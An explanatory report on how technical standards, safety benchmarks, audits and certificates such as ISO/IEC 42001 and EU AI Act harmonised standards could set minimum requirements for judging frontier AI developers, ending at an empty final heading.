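# Technical standards and safety benchmarks as the minimum for judging, certifying and auditing AI developers

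## Standards, benchmarks, audits and certificates: how they fit together

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods that different people can apply repeatedly and check. Manufacturers make water pipes and electrical appliances to standards, laboratories test samples, and certifiers vouch for the results. Artificial intelligence has only parts of this system. Developers publish their models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, and some let outside assessors examine a model before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes this kind of checking as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

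One proposal is to treat a published standard as the minimum that a developer must meet to be judged acceptable, whatever else it does. The debate mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level.

### The two jobs of a floor

A minimum standard lets outsiders judge a developer. A hospital or an insurer cannot inspect a model's internals, and would learn little if it could. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, points out that conformance to a known standard is an efficient way to tell a buyer that a product is safe and suitable. The legal meaning of reasonable care in deploying a frontier model is also unsettled, so a court may later find a company negligent for a decision that looked sensible at the time. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and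 colleagues, 2026), a credible audit would let the company document its care in advance.

A minimum standard also gives auditors shared criteria to audit against. Without one, two auditors could honestly disagree about whether a developer protects its model weights well. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model.) An auditor who has spent a career in banks might find the protection poor, while one who has mostly seen software start-ups might find it excellent, even if both read the same records and interviewed the same staff. The developer could then publish only the favorable report.

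Suppose both auditors now apply the criterion that two named employees must approve every copy of the weights and the system must log the approvals. Each auditor checks three months of logs, finds two approvals for only 37 of 40 copies, and reports a failure. Their backgrounds no longer matter much. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says in its guidance that without criteria, any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding".

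Somebody has to choose the criteria, and that choice can change the result. In ICAEW's example, two assessors measuring customer satisfaction could reach different answers about the same company if one counts complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and the other counts repeat purchases within three months. ICAEW therefore expects criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that similarly qualified people would reach reasonably consistent results with them.

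A widely recognised standard may still be unsuitable to audit against. Buyers everywhere know ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, but ICAEW does not regard it as suitable criteria for assurance on its own. Someone must first turn it into control objectives specific to the company. ICAEW suggests a test for laws and regulations that works as well for an AI standard. The text is too vague to audit against if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it.

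### Four kinds of standard

People who call for "AI safety standards" may have any of four quite different documents in mind.

A product or performance standard specifies what a product must do. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe that must withstand a given pressure, whatever it is made of. They contrast this with a design standard, which would require copper of a given gauge and diameter, ruling out stainless steel even if steel worked better. For AI, a performance standard might cap how often a model gives dangerous help, while a design standard might prescribe a particular filter. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for innovation, but add that a standard must cover every characteristic that matters to its purpose. For example, a standard for the electrical safety of a coffee pot must cover the heating element as well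 as the cord.

Test-method standards specify how a laboratory should measure something, such as how to sample the pipe and apply the pressure. Safety benchmarks belong in this category. A benchmark produces a score, which becomes a requirement only when somebody sets a pass mark, the minimum acceptable score. Much government effort currently goes into this kind of measurement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes nine countries and the European Union and has refocused on the science behind AI evaluations.

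Management-system standards cover how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, handles risk and corrects faults. ISO 9001 applies to quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001 to AI management. A certifier compares the organisation's documented policies and procedures with the standard, then conducts continuing audits to check whether staff follow them. The certificate covers how the organisation runs itself, within a stated scope, but not how any particular product performs.

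Professional standards for auditors apply to the assessor. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems, and ISAE 3000 for accountants who give assurance on non-financial matters. AI assessors have begun to write their own standards. SecureBio, which tests models for biosecurity risks before release, co-developed and adopted AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a membership body for assessors. To meet the part of AEF-1 on sufficient access and resources, SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the ones that developers will deploy. AEF-1 sets no minimum for the developer, so an assessor could follow it fully and still find that the model is dangerous.

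### From requirement to certificate

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint publication of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out the international vocabulary for it.

Assessment starts with a requirement, a "need or expectation that is stated", which can be detailed or general. An assessor compares the evidence with a set of requirements, called criteria. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allows these criteria to be clauses of a standard, laws and regulations, or an organisation's own policies. The last option is important in AI because most frontier developers set out their detailed safety commitments in their own documents.

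ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable, so a manager's assurance that all is well does not count as evidence until the auditor can check it. The auditor compares the evidence with a criterion to reach a finding of conformity or nonconformity. An audit usually produces many findings, which the auditor weighs together to reach a conclusion.

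Before issuing a certificate, a certifier reviews whether the selection of evidence and the tests were suitable and adequate, then decides whether they demonstrate that the object meets the requirements. ISO/IEC caution that the assurance a certificate provides is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Where the assurance has to last, the certifier repeats some of the checks at intervals, a practice called surveillance.

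Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. They examine whether a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial, and formally recognise it for specific tasks. The chain of checks ends with these bodies, which, as Carnahan and Phelps explain, declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them. Peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies examine one another, gives some further confidence.

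### Who assesses, and what to call the work

A first-party assessment is one that the developer does itself. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, typically a customer. A third-party assessor must be independent of the provider and have no user interest in the product. If a developer hires a consultant and directs the work, ISO/IEC still class the assessment as first-party because the developer controls it.

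AI companies use these terms more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, says "third-party" assessors may, among other functions, provide extra expertise or capacity for a developer's own internal testing. ISO/IEC would class that work as first-party if the developer controls it. Even the official texts differ in how they treat regulators. ISO/IEC counts regulators that protect consumers as second parties because they represent users, whereas ISO's auditing guidelines class statutory and regulatory audits as third-party.

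The name of the final statement depends on who issues it. A developer that attests to its own conformity issues a declaration, while only a third party can issue a certification. Carnahan and Phelps consider declarations a normal choice where nonconformity carries little risk, or where suitable penalties or means of recall exist. Few people would call severe AI risks small, and whether suitable penalties or means of recall exist depends on the law.

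Evaluation, audit and certification are also easy to confuse. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. An evaluator can report that a model answered 62 per cent of a set of questions without judging whether that is a good score. An audit is a structured check of whether a developer or system meets stated criteria, or whether its claims are true, and it ends in a report, which may list many failures. Certification goes further: a third party states in writing that the requirements are met.

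Two audits against the same criteria can also deserve different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to express this difference, and consider the top two not yet feasible. The levels range from audits that rely heavily on information from the company to audits in which the auditor has checked enough to rule out significant deception.

### One requirement, worked through

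Almost everybody would accept the requirement "The model must not give instructions for making a weapon." The table uses invented numbers to show how this requirement is handled at each stage, from standard to certificate.

| Step | What happens | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The drafters put the sentence in a standard. | Is a hunting knife a weapon? Does a paragraph from a chemistry textbook count as instructions? |
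| Criterion | The drafters make it checkable: out of 1,000 requests about explosives and chemical or biological weapons, the model may give usable instructions at most five times. | Which weapons to include, whether to test the model with its filters on, and why five. |
| Sampling | A laboratory selects the 1,000 requests. | How devious the requests should be, and in which languages. |
| Test | The laboratory sends the requests under fixed settings, and graders mark each answer. | What a grader accepts as "usable". |
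| Finding | The graders mark three answers as usable. Three is below the limit, so the finding is conformity. | None. This is arithmetic. |
| Review and decision | The certifier asks whether the test was adequate, and decides. | Whether a test in English, say, can support a conclusion about a model on sale worldwide. |
| Certificate | The certifier states that a named version, with named filters, met the requirement on a given date. | How widely to draw the scope. |
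| Surveillance | The developer updates the model, and the certifier considers a retest. | Which changes are large enough to matter. |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body examines the certifier. | Whether its staff know enough about both weapons and AI models. |

The sentence in the standard uses the words "must not", but the criterion allows five failures. A buyer who sees the certificate beside that sentence will probably assume the model had no failures, when it gave out usable weapon instructions three times.

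An inspector could have applied the sentence directly, without a criterion, because ISO/IEC allow inspection against general requirements on the basis of professional judgement. When there is a written criterion, its drafters make much of that judgement in advance, and anyone can read and dispute their choices, though the choices may still be poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise. Both problems occur in the first four rows of the table, before there is a result to dispute.

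Surveillance is harder for AI than for pipes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They want every audit finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when a key condition fails.

### Standards, incentives and evidence

A minimum standard and a way to check it do not give a developer a reason to comply. In his essay *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage, lead author of the auditing paper, argues that governing frontier AI requires standards for safety and security, incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they do.

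Brundage uses "standards" more broadly than ISO would, to mean any detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough". Such an account could exist without a formal technical standard, and a formal standard could sit behind a paywall where few people read it, which Brundage says is common. As an incentive to comply, Brundage would most like a US federal law that fines violators while rewarding honest reports of mistakes. Other sources of pressure include government purchasing rules, insurers' conditions and investors' checks, and Brundage wants several at once, partly to prevent the industry from capturing any single one. Evidence comes from developers' disclosures, external assessment and protected whistleblowers. The better whistleblowers are protected, the more outsiders can infer from nobody having come forward.

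Audits and certificates therefore supply only part of one of the three elements. Brundage does not present the triad as complete, and lists technical safety work and society's resilience to accidents and misuse among its omissions.

Most of the disagreement is about what the minimum should require. Some would certify sound management, because they think a well-run company will catch risks that fixed tests miss. Others want measured results, with a pass mark that the model itself must reach. Others would hold each developer to the promises in its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks. Some care most about who writes the rules, whether that is a government-licensed private verifier (an independent verification organisation, or IVO), an industry body or a public regulator.

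## Certifying how a developer is run

A test result applies to the model tested, but developers replace their models every few months. If a laboratory spends six weeks testing a model released in March and the developer releases a new one by July, the laboratory must start again. The people who choose the tests, delay releases and handle reports of misuse will mostly be the same in July, and will follow much the same procedures. If an assessor finds that those procedures work, that is also some evidence about models the developer has not yet built.

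This is the main argument for certifying the organisation instead of the model. An assessor of the organisation can also check things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as how easily a thief could copy the weights, or whether an engineer who spots a problem has anyone to tell. A company that searches for new risks may find dangers that the writers of a fixed test never thought of.

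Companies already certify their quality management and information security in this way. Oracle helped develop the AI version and holds a certificate. It argues that AI governance needs a repeatable management system that can keep pace with the technology, rather than ad hoc checklists.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text without changes. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the main requirements, under the same headings as ISO's other management-system standards, so a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate already has much of the management system it needs.

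| Clause | What the organisation must do | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities the system covers and whose requirements it will address | The written scope |
| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy, and the names of those responsible |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, and define how to assess and treat risks | The criteria and the treatment plan |
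| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Training records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur | The latest risk assessment |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor the system, audit it internally and have top management review it | Internal audit reports |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | The record of a fault and its repair |

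Clause 6 covers most of the work on risk. The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies its AI risks and estimates their likelihood and their possible effects on the organisation, individuals and societies. After comparing the results with its criteria, it decides how to treat each risk and chooses controls. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a filter on a model's answers or a rule that two people must approve a release. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains. A separate impact assessment must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

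Annex A lists 38 reference controls in nine areas, including AI policies, data and relations with suppliers. Many require the organisation to define or document something, such as how it acquired its data. The organisation must also keep event logs, at least while the system is in use, and give people a way to report concerns, for which the accompanying guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals. No control specifically covers the theft of model weights or testing for dangerous capabilities, although the guidance lists "model stealing" among the threats to consider.

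An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls. It writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. A company that buys a finished chatbot might reasonably exclude the controls on preparing training data, but one that trains its own models would struggle to justify excluding them. The organisation can also add its own controls, and a frontier developer would need to because of what the annex omits.

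The standard lets each organisation set risk criteria that fit its context. The same text has to work for a bank, a hospital and a frontier developer, and no single limit would suit all of them.

### How a certification audit works

The general procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems. In the first stage, auditors judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. They mainly review documents, including the scope, the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. This review can expose weak applications. In SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, Matt Davies, the compliance-software company's chief product officer, says he regularly sees a strong AI policy alongside a statement of applicability that marks half the annex "not applicable" without supporting evidence.

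In the second stage, the auditors usually visit the company, interview staff and sample records to check whether it does what its documents describe. Suppose the company's procedure requires the head of safety to sign off every release. The auditors pick four releases from the past year and ask for the signatures. If one is missing, they record a nonconformity. The company then has to correct it, find the cause and check whether it has happened elsewhere. Auditors treat a nonconformity as major if it casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its intended results. One missing signature would probably be minor, but four missing signatures would be major, and the company would have to fix the problem before it could get a certificate.

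Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, reviews a company's risk assessment by looking for a documented process that considers the likelihood and impact of each risk and compares the risk with the company's own criteria.

People who did not take part in the audit then review the report and decide whether to certify. A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the system, and carries out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. While the certificate is valid, the certifier can suspend, withdraw or narrow it.

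One of Google's information-security certificates, from EY CertifyPoint (2024), for example, applies only to listed services and locations. The previous certification cycle ended in May 2021 and this one in May 2024, with surveillance audits until then. The certificate refers to a statement of applicability dated August 11, 2023. Without that statement, a reader cannot tell which controls Google chose to apply.

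A frontier developer can release several models between two surveillance audits. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes occur, so at the next visit the auditors can check whether the company did one for each release. But by the time they discover that an assessment is missing, the public will have been using the model for months.

### Rules for the certifiers

Certifiers need some knowledge of AI to do this work well. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, from the British standards body (BSI, 2025), describes AI management systems as a new certification market.

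In the final draft, ISO/IEC (2025) required the certifier to have knowledge of AI techniques, the relevant law, the client's sector and its products, which can be spread across a team. The certifier must define how deep this knowledge should be, which gives it some of the freedom that ISO/IEC 42001 gives its clients. The length of an audit depends on how many people work on the client's AI systems over their life cycle, with adjustments for other factors.

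To prevent conflicts of interest, the draft also bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". The certifier may teach public courses, and during an audit it may point out room for improvement as long as it does not recommend a specific solution. It must also have insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, to cover damage that results from a client's failure to meet ISO/IEC 42001. The draft distinguishes this cover from product liability.

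Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, announced Google Cloud's certificate in December 2024, and Anthropic announced its own a month later. Both companies therefore got their first certificates before the rules for AI certifiers took effect.

### The NIST framework

Many organisations use the AI Risk Management Framework instead, or as well. NIST published the first version in January 2023 and organised it around four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and accountability. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means prioritising them and acting on them. The framework is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

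A company can still ask an outsider to assess it against the framework. Google Cloud reports that Coalfire, a private assessor, reviewed it against both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. But a review against the NIST framework produces an assessor's opinion, which no accreditation body supervises as it would a certificate.

The two documents overlap a good deal. NIST has matched items in its framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it pairs its item on keeping an inventory of AI systems with the guidance on documenting data, tools, computing resources and staff. Other matches are looser. NIST pairs its item on safely retiring AI systems with the guidance on a control for operation and monitoring, whose minimum elements are monitoring, repairs, updates and support. A company that has done the work for one document has already done some of the work for the other, but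 it cannot assume it meets both.

This sort of matching is useful because there are so many documents to choose from. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and finds that companies are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

### Which developers hold certificates

Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman, which the US accreditation body ANAB has accredited, issued the certificate. Neither the announcement nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, gives the certificate's scope. Anthropic also lists the standard among its credentials in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, and directs users of its consumer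 products elsewhere. A buyer who wants to know whether the certificate covers the training of new models would have to consult the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center.

Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified. These are products and services, and the list does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

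OpenAI's certification status is less clear. OpenAI states that it "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its consumer and business products and models. It uses the word "certifications" for its security and privacy systems, but not for this one. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products each outside audit covers and has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO certifications, none of which is ISO/IEC 42001. Since a company can run such a system without having it certified, these statements do not establish that OpenAI holds a certificate.

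Microsoft's certificate covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. Azure AI Foundry Models includes OpenAI models, but the certificate concerns Microsoft's management of the service, so it doesn't assure customers about how OpenAI trained those models. IBM's certificate is more closely tied to model development. It covers the management system for IBM's Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, though few people would count IBM as a frontier developer.

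Scope also affects whose decisions the auditors examine. If the management system covers only part of a company, ISO/IEC 42001 defines "top management" as the people who run that part. An audit to certify a cloud service could therefore leave out the executives who decide whether to train a more dangerous model.

### A careful process can approve a dangerous model

The main objection to this approach is that ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on risk. In the earlier invented test, a laboratory sends a model 1,000 requests for help with weapons. Suppose one developer accepts at most five usable answers, another accepts up to 50, and each tests its model and gets 30. The first developer has to add safeguards or find a manager willing to accept the remaining risk, while the second can release its model at once. Both can hold the same certificate if they follow their own procedures and keep good records.

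The developer can even change its requirements after a failed test. Under the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, an organisation whose system cannot meet its documented criteria should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies" of the system's intended use and performance requirements. The organisation could restrict the system to safer uses, but it could also lower the performance requirements.

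Certifiers openly acknowledge how little a certificate guarantees. In a certificate for Google's quality management, EY CertifyPoint (2026) warns that the document does not assure how well the company performs. The certificate also does not authorise Google to label its products. The limits of such certificates became notorious when the French company PIP filled breast implants with unapproved silicone while holding a certificate for its quality system.

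The objection is correct about the standard's text, but the process still has some value. A developer with lax criteria has to apply them where an auditor can see them, and designated managers have to approve the risk that remains. If the model later does harm, a court could ask for those records. The public will probably never see them, because the standard does not require companies to publish their risk criteria.

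Defenders reply that a process standard should not be expected to suffice on its own. Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends combining it with other standards, including sector-specific ones. A medical device maker, for instance, would also follow ISO 13485 on quality management and IEC 62304 on software. ISO (2025) confirms that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 can be part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products. To avoid duplicate work, the product certifier would accept the management certificate as evidence about the developer's processes, and then test the model against a limit.

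Testing models and certifying how a developer is run would each make up for a weakness in the other. A laboratory that bursts a few water pipes learns only about those pipes, but the factory's quality system gives reason to think the rest are similar. A developer's process could give the same kind of assurance about small updates to a model that has passed its tests. It would give less assurance about a new model, because a pipe factory tries to make the same pipe every time, while a frontier developer tries to make something more capable.

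Combining management certification with product certification is also optional. A developer can obtain the management certificate alone and advertise it, as long as it doesn't present the certificate as covering the product. A combined scheme would need a product standard that sets a limit, and neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 42006 sets one.

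## When the law relies on a published standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but a standard has more force when the law attaches consequences to it. In the EU, regulators must presume that companies following certain standards comply with parts of the AI Act. Some US states have offered companies a defence if they follow a recognised framework. A US jury in a negligence case may also treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would do.

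### Why legislators leave out the detail

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could measure accuracy by how often the software agrees with experienced recruiters, or by how well the applicants it recommended are doing a year later. The Act does not specify which measure to use or what score is enough. Few legislators know enough about software testing to decide, and they would have to decide separately for facial recognition and for software that helps run a power grid.

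The EU had already faced this problem with toys and machinery. In 1985 it adopted the "New Approach", which the European Commission describes in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Under this approach, legislation contains only "essential requirements", and standards supply the technical details. Engineers who know the products can then debate test methods, and can later replace an outdated test without asking legislators to amend the law.

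Companies also gain certainty. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), by CEN-CENELEC, the two private bodies that write most European standards, makes this argument and adds that standards help turn regulation into usable engineering practice. With a published method, the maker of the hiring software can test its product before selling it, rather than risk learning what "appropriate" meant only when a regulator objects.

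### How a European standard gets its legal force

The EU calls the standards that play this role harmonised standards. The Commission requests them, and they bring legal benefits once the EU's Official Journal cites them. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, set up the committee JTC 21 in June 2021 to write the harmonised standards for AI. The first of these to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates of its adoption and citation.

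| Step | Who acts | What happened with EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | It asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023 and revised the request in June 2025. |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | They wrote a draft, known as prEN 18286. |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country | People commented on the draft through their national standards body. |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | They adopted the standard on July 12, 2026. |
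| Review and citation | The Commission | It cited the standard in the Official Journal on October 14, 2026. |
| Presumption of conformity | Regulators | They presume that a provider following the standard meets the Act's requirements for quality management, in Article 17. |

The European Commission observes the drafting but does not take part in it. Its reply to the Ombudsman says seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in progress. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks whether it gives the protection the Act requires, and can refuse to cite it. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

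Article 40 of the Act creates the presumption of conformity. A regulator who believes a system breaks the rules can still act, but has to overcome the presumption first. The presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard covers, as the European Commission notes in its request to the standards bodies. A company may also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way.

Ignoring a harmonised standard can be expensive, however. A company that sells a facial identification system may assess the system itself if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has designated. Some makers of regulated products face a similar choice. In these cases the standard replaces the outside assessor rather than guiding the assessor's checks. The quality of the standard therefore matters a great deal, because the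 system might go on sale without an independent check.

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. It can do this only if the Official Journal cites no suitable standard and none is likely within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. A company that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

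### Late standards and postponed duties

The standards bodies missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for the standards and an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Disagreement over what to write contributed to the delay. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, noted in 2024 that JTC 21's members had often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope.

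CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures". The law firm CMS explains that the package cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, the usual reason for trusting a committee's text.

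Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and amended the Act. It moved the duties to December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Its preamble gives four reasons for the delay: late standards, late common specifications (the Commission's fallback when standards are not ready), late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

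In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the remaining standards are late again, unless legislators vote for another delay.

As of October 2026, more than three years after requesting standards for the AI Act, the Commission had cited only EN 18286 in the Official Journal, and JTC 21 was still working on the rest. That first standard took much longer to write than the Digital Omnibus, which went from proposal to adoption in about eight months, though standards may still be quicker than laws to revise.

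EN 18286 covers how a provider governs itself, controls a system over its life cycle and keeps documents. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it is tied to the Act's legal requirements, but it is still a standard for managing an organisation, so CEN-CENELEC overstates its effect in writing that it "changes everything". A maker of hiring software that follows it will find it easier to comply with Article 17, but still has no cited standard for how accurate its software should be.

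### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Frontier developers mainly fall under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

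No harmonised standard covers these duties, and the Parliament's researchers found that the Commission had not even requested one by October 2026. Instead, developers have a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter has much in common with a management-system standard. Under Commitment 8, for instance, a developer must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that it works. It must also describe these roles in its safety framework and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. It is not obvious from the text how to divide the roles. About 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's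 *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted the commitment using ordinary methods of legal analysis and added a detailed checklist.

The Code has weaker legal standing than a harmonised standard. A developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they give no presumption of conformity. If the Commission investigates a developer that has followed the Code in full, the developer can offer its record as evidence, and the Commission judges how much that record proves. If the developer had followed a cited standard instead, the Commission would have to start from the presumption that it complied.

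The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act. The Commission must still assess whether the Code covers the Act's obligations and publish the result. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the Parliament's researchers point out that only the standards carry a presumption of conformity.

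### Safe harbours and defences in US states

US legislators more often reward compliance with a standard after something has gone wrong. They do this through safe harbours, which protect a company from some liability if it followed a named standard or practice. A safe harbour is often an affirmative defence, which the company has to raise and prove.

Ohio passed an early law of this kind, for cybersecurity, in 2018. If hackers steal customers' data and the customers sue, a company has a defence against some of their claims when its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 27001 or NIST's cybersecurity framework. The company does not have to show that its security was good enough to stop the hackers.

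Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, following a published standard can help a company defend itself. The Act forbids a few practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. Discovering the violation through testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave, can also protect the company.

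To be protected in Texas, a company must follow the framework and also have found the problem itself, which gives it a reason to look for problems. But this protection is less useful than it first appears, because several of the main prohibitions apply only to companies that act with intent. A company that carefully manages its risks is unlikely to build a system in order to discriminate.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems, whether or not anyone intended it. A company would have had a defence if it found and fixed a violation while complying with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A careful company could well have needed that defence, because software can discriminate without its makers noticing. But the legislature postponed the act from February to June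 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before it took effect. As a result, no company used the defence and no court had to decide what complying with the NIST framework means.

That question would have been hard to answer because the framework sets no limit on risk. A legislature that offers a defence for following the framework lets the defendant decide how much harm is acceptable.

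### Industry custom in negligence law

Where no statute offers a defence, a person harmed by an AI system may sue the company for negligence, arguing that it did not take reasonable care. Companies often answer that they did what everyone else in their industry does. The leading American case on that argument is The T.J. Hooper, which concerned tugboats.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the coast from Virginia towards New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The weather service had broadcast radio warnings that would have led a prudent captain to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still held the owners of these two tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that courts "must in the end say what is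 required", because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new and available precaution.

American courts still follow this rule. They treat compliance with industry custom as evidence of due care, but not as proof of it, and departure from custom as evidence of negligence. They often treat voluntary technical standards much the same way.

Suppose a published standard requires two employees to approve every copy of a model's weights. A developer lets one employee copy them alone, and a thief bribes that employee and uses the model to attack a hospital. The hospital's lawyers will show the jury the standard. Now suppose the developer did require two approvals, but the thief got in through an old software flaw that a free update would have fixed. The developer will show the jury the same standard, and the hospital's lawyers will cite *The T.J. Hooper*. (They would also have to show that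 the developer owed the hospital a duty and that its carelessness caused the harm, which may be harder.)

The rule is particularly useful for frontier AI because the industry is so small. When five or six companies train the most capable models, the custom is whatever those companies do. If following custom were enough to meet the legal duty, the likely defendants would be defining that duty themselves. The drawback is that a company cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough, because a jury will decide after the accident. The EU's system offers more certainty, but only if its standards are finished.

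### Private committees and questions of rights

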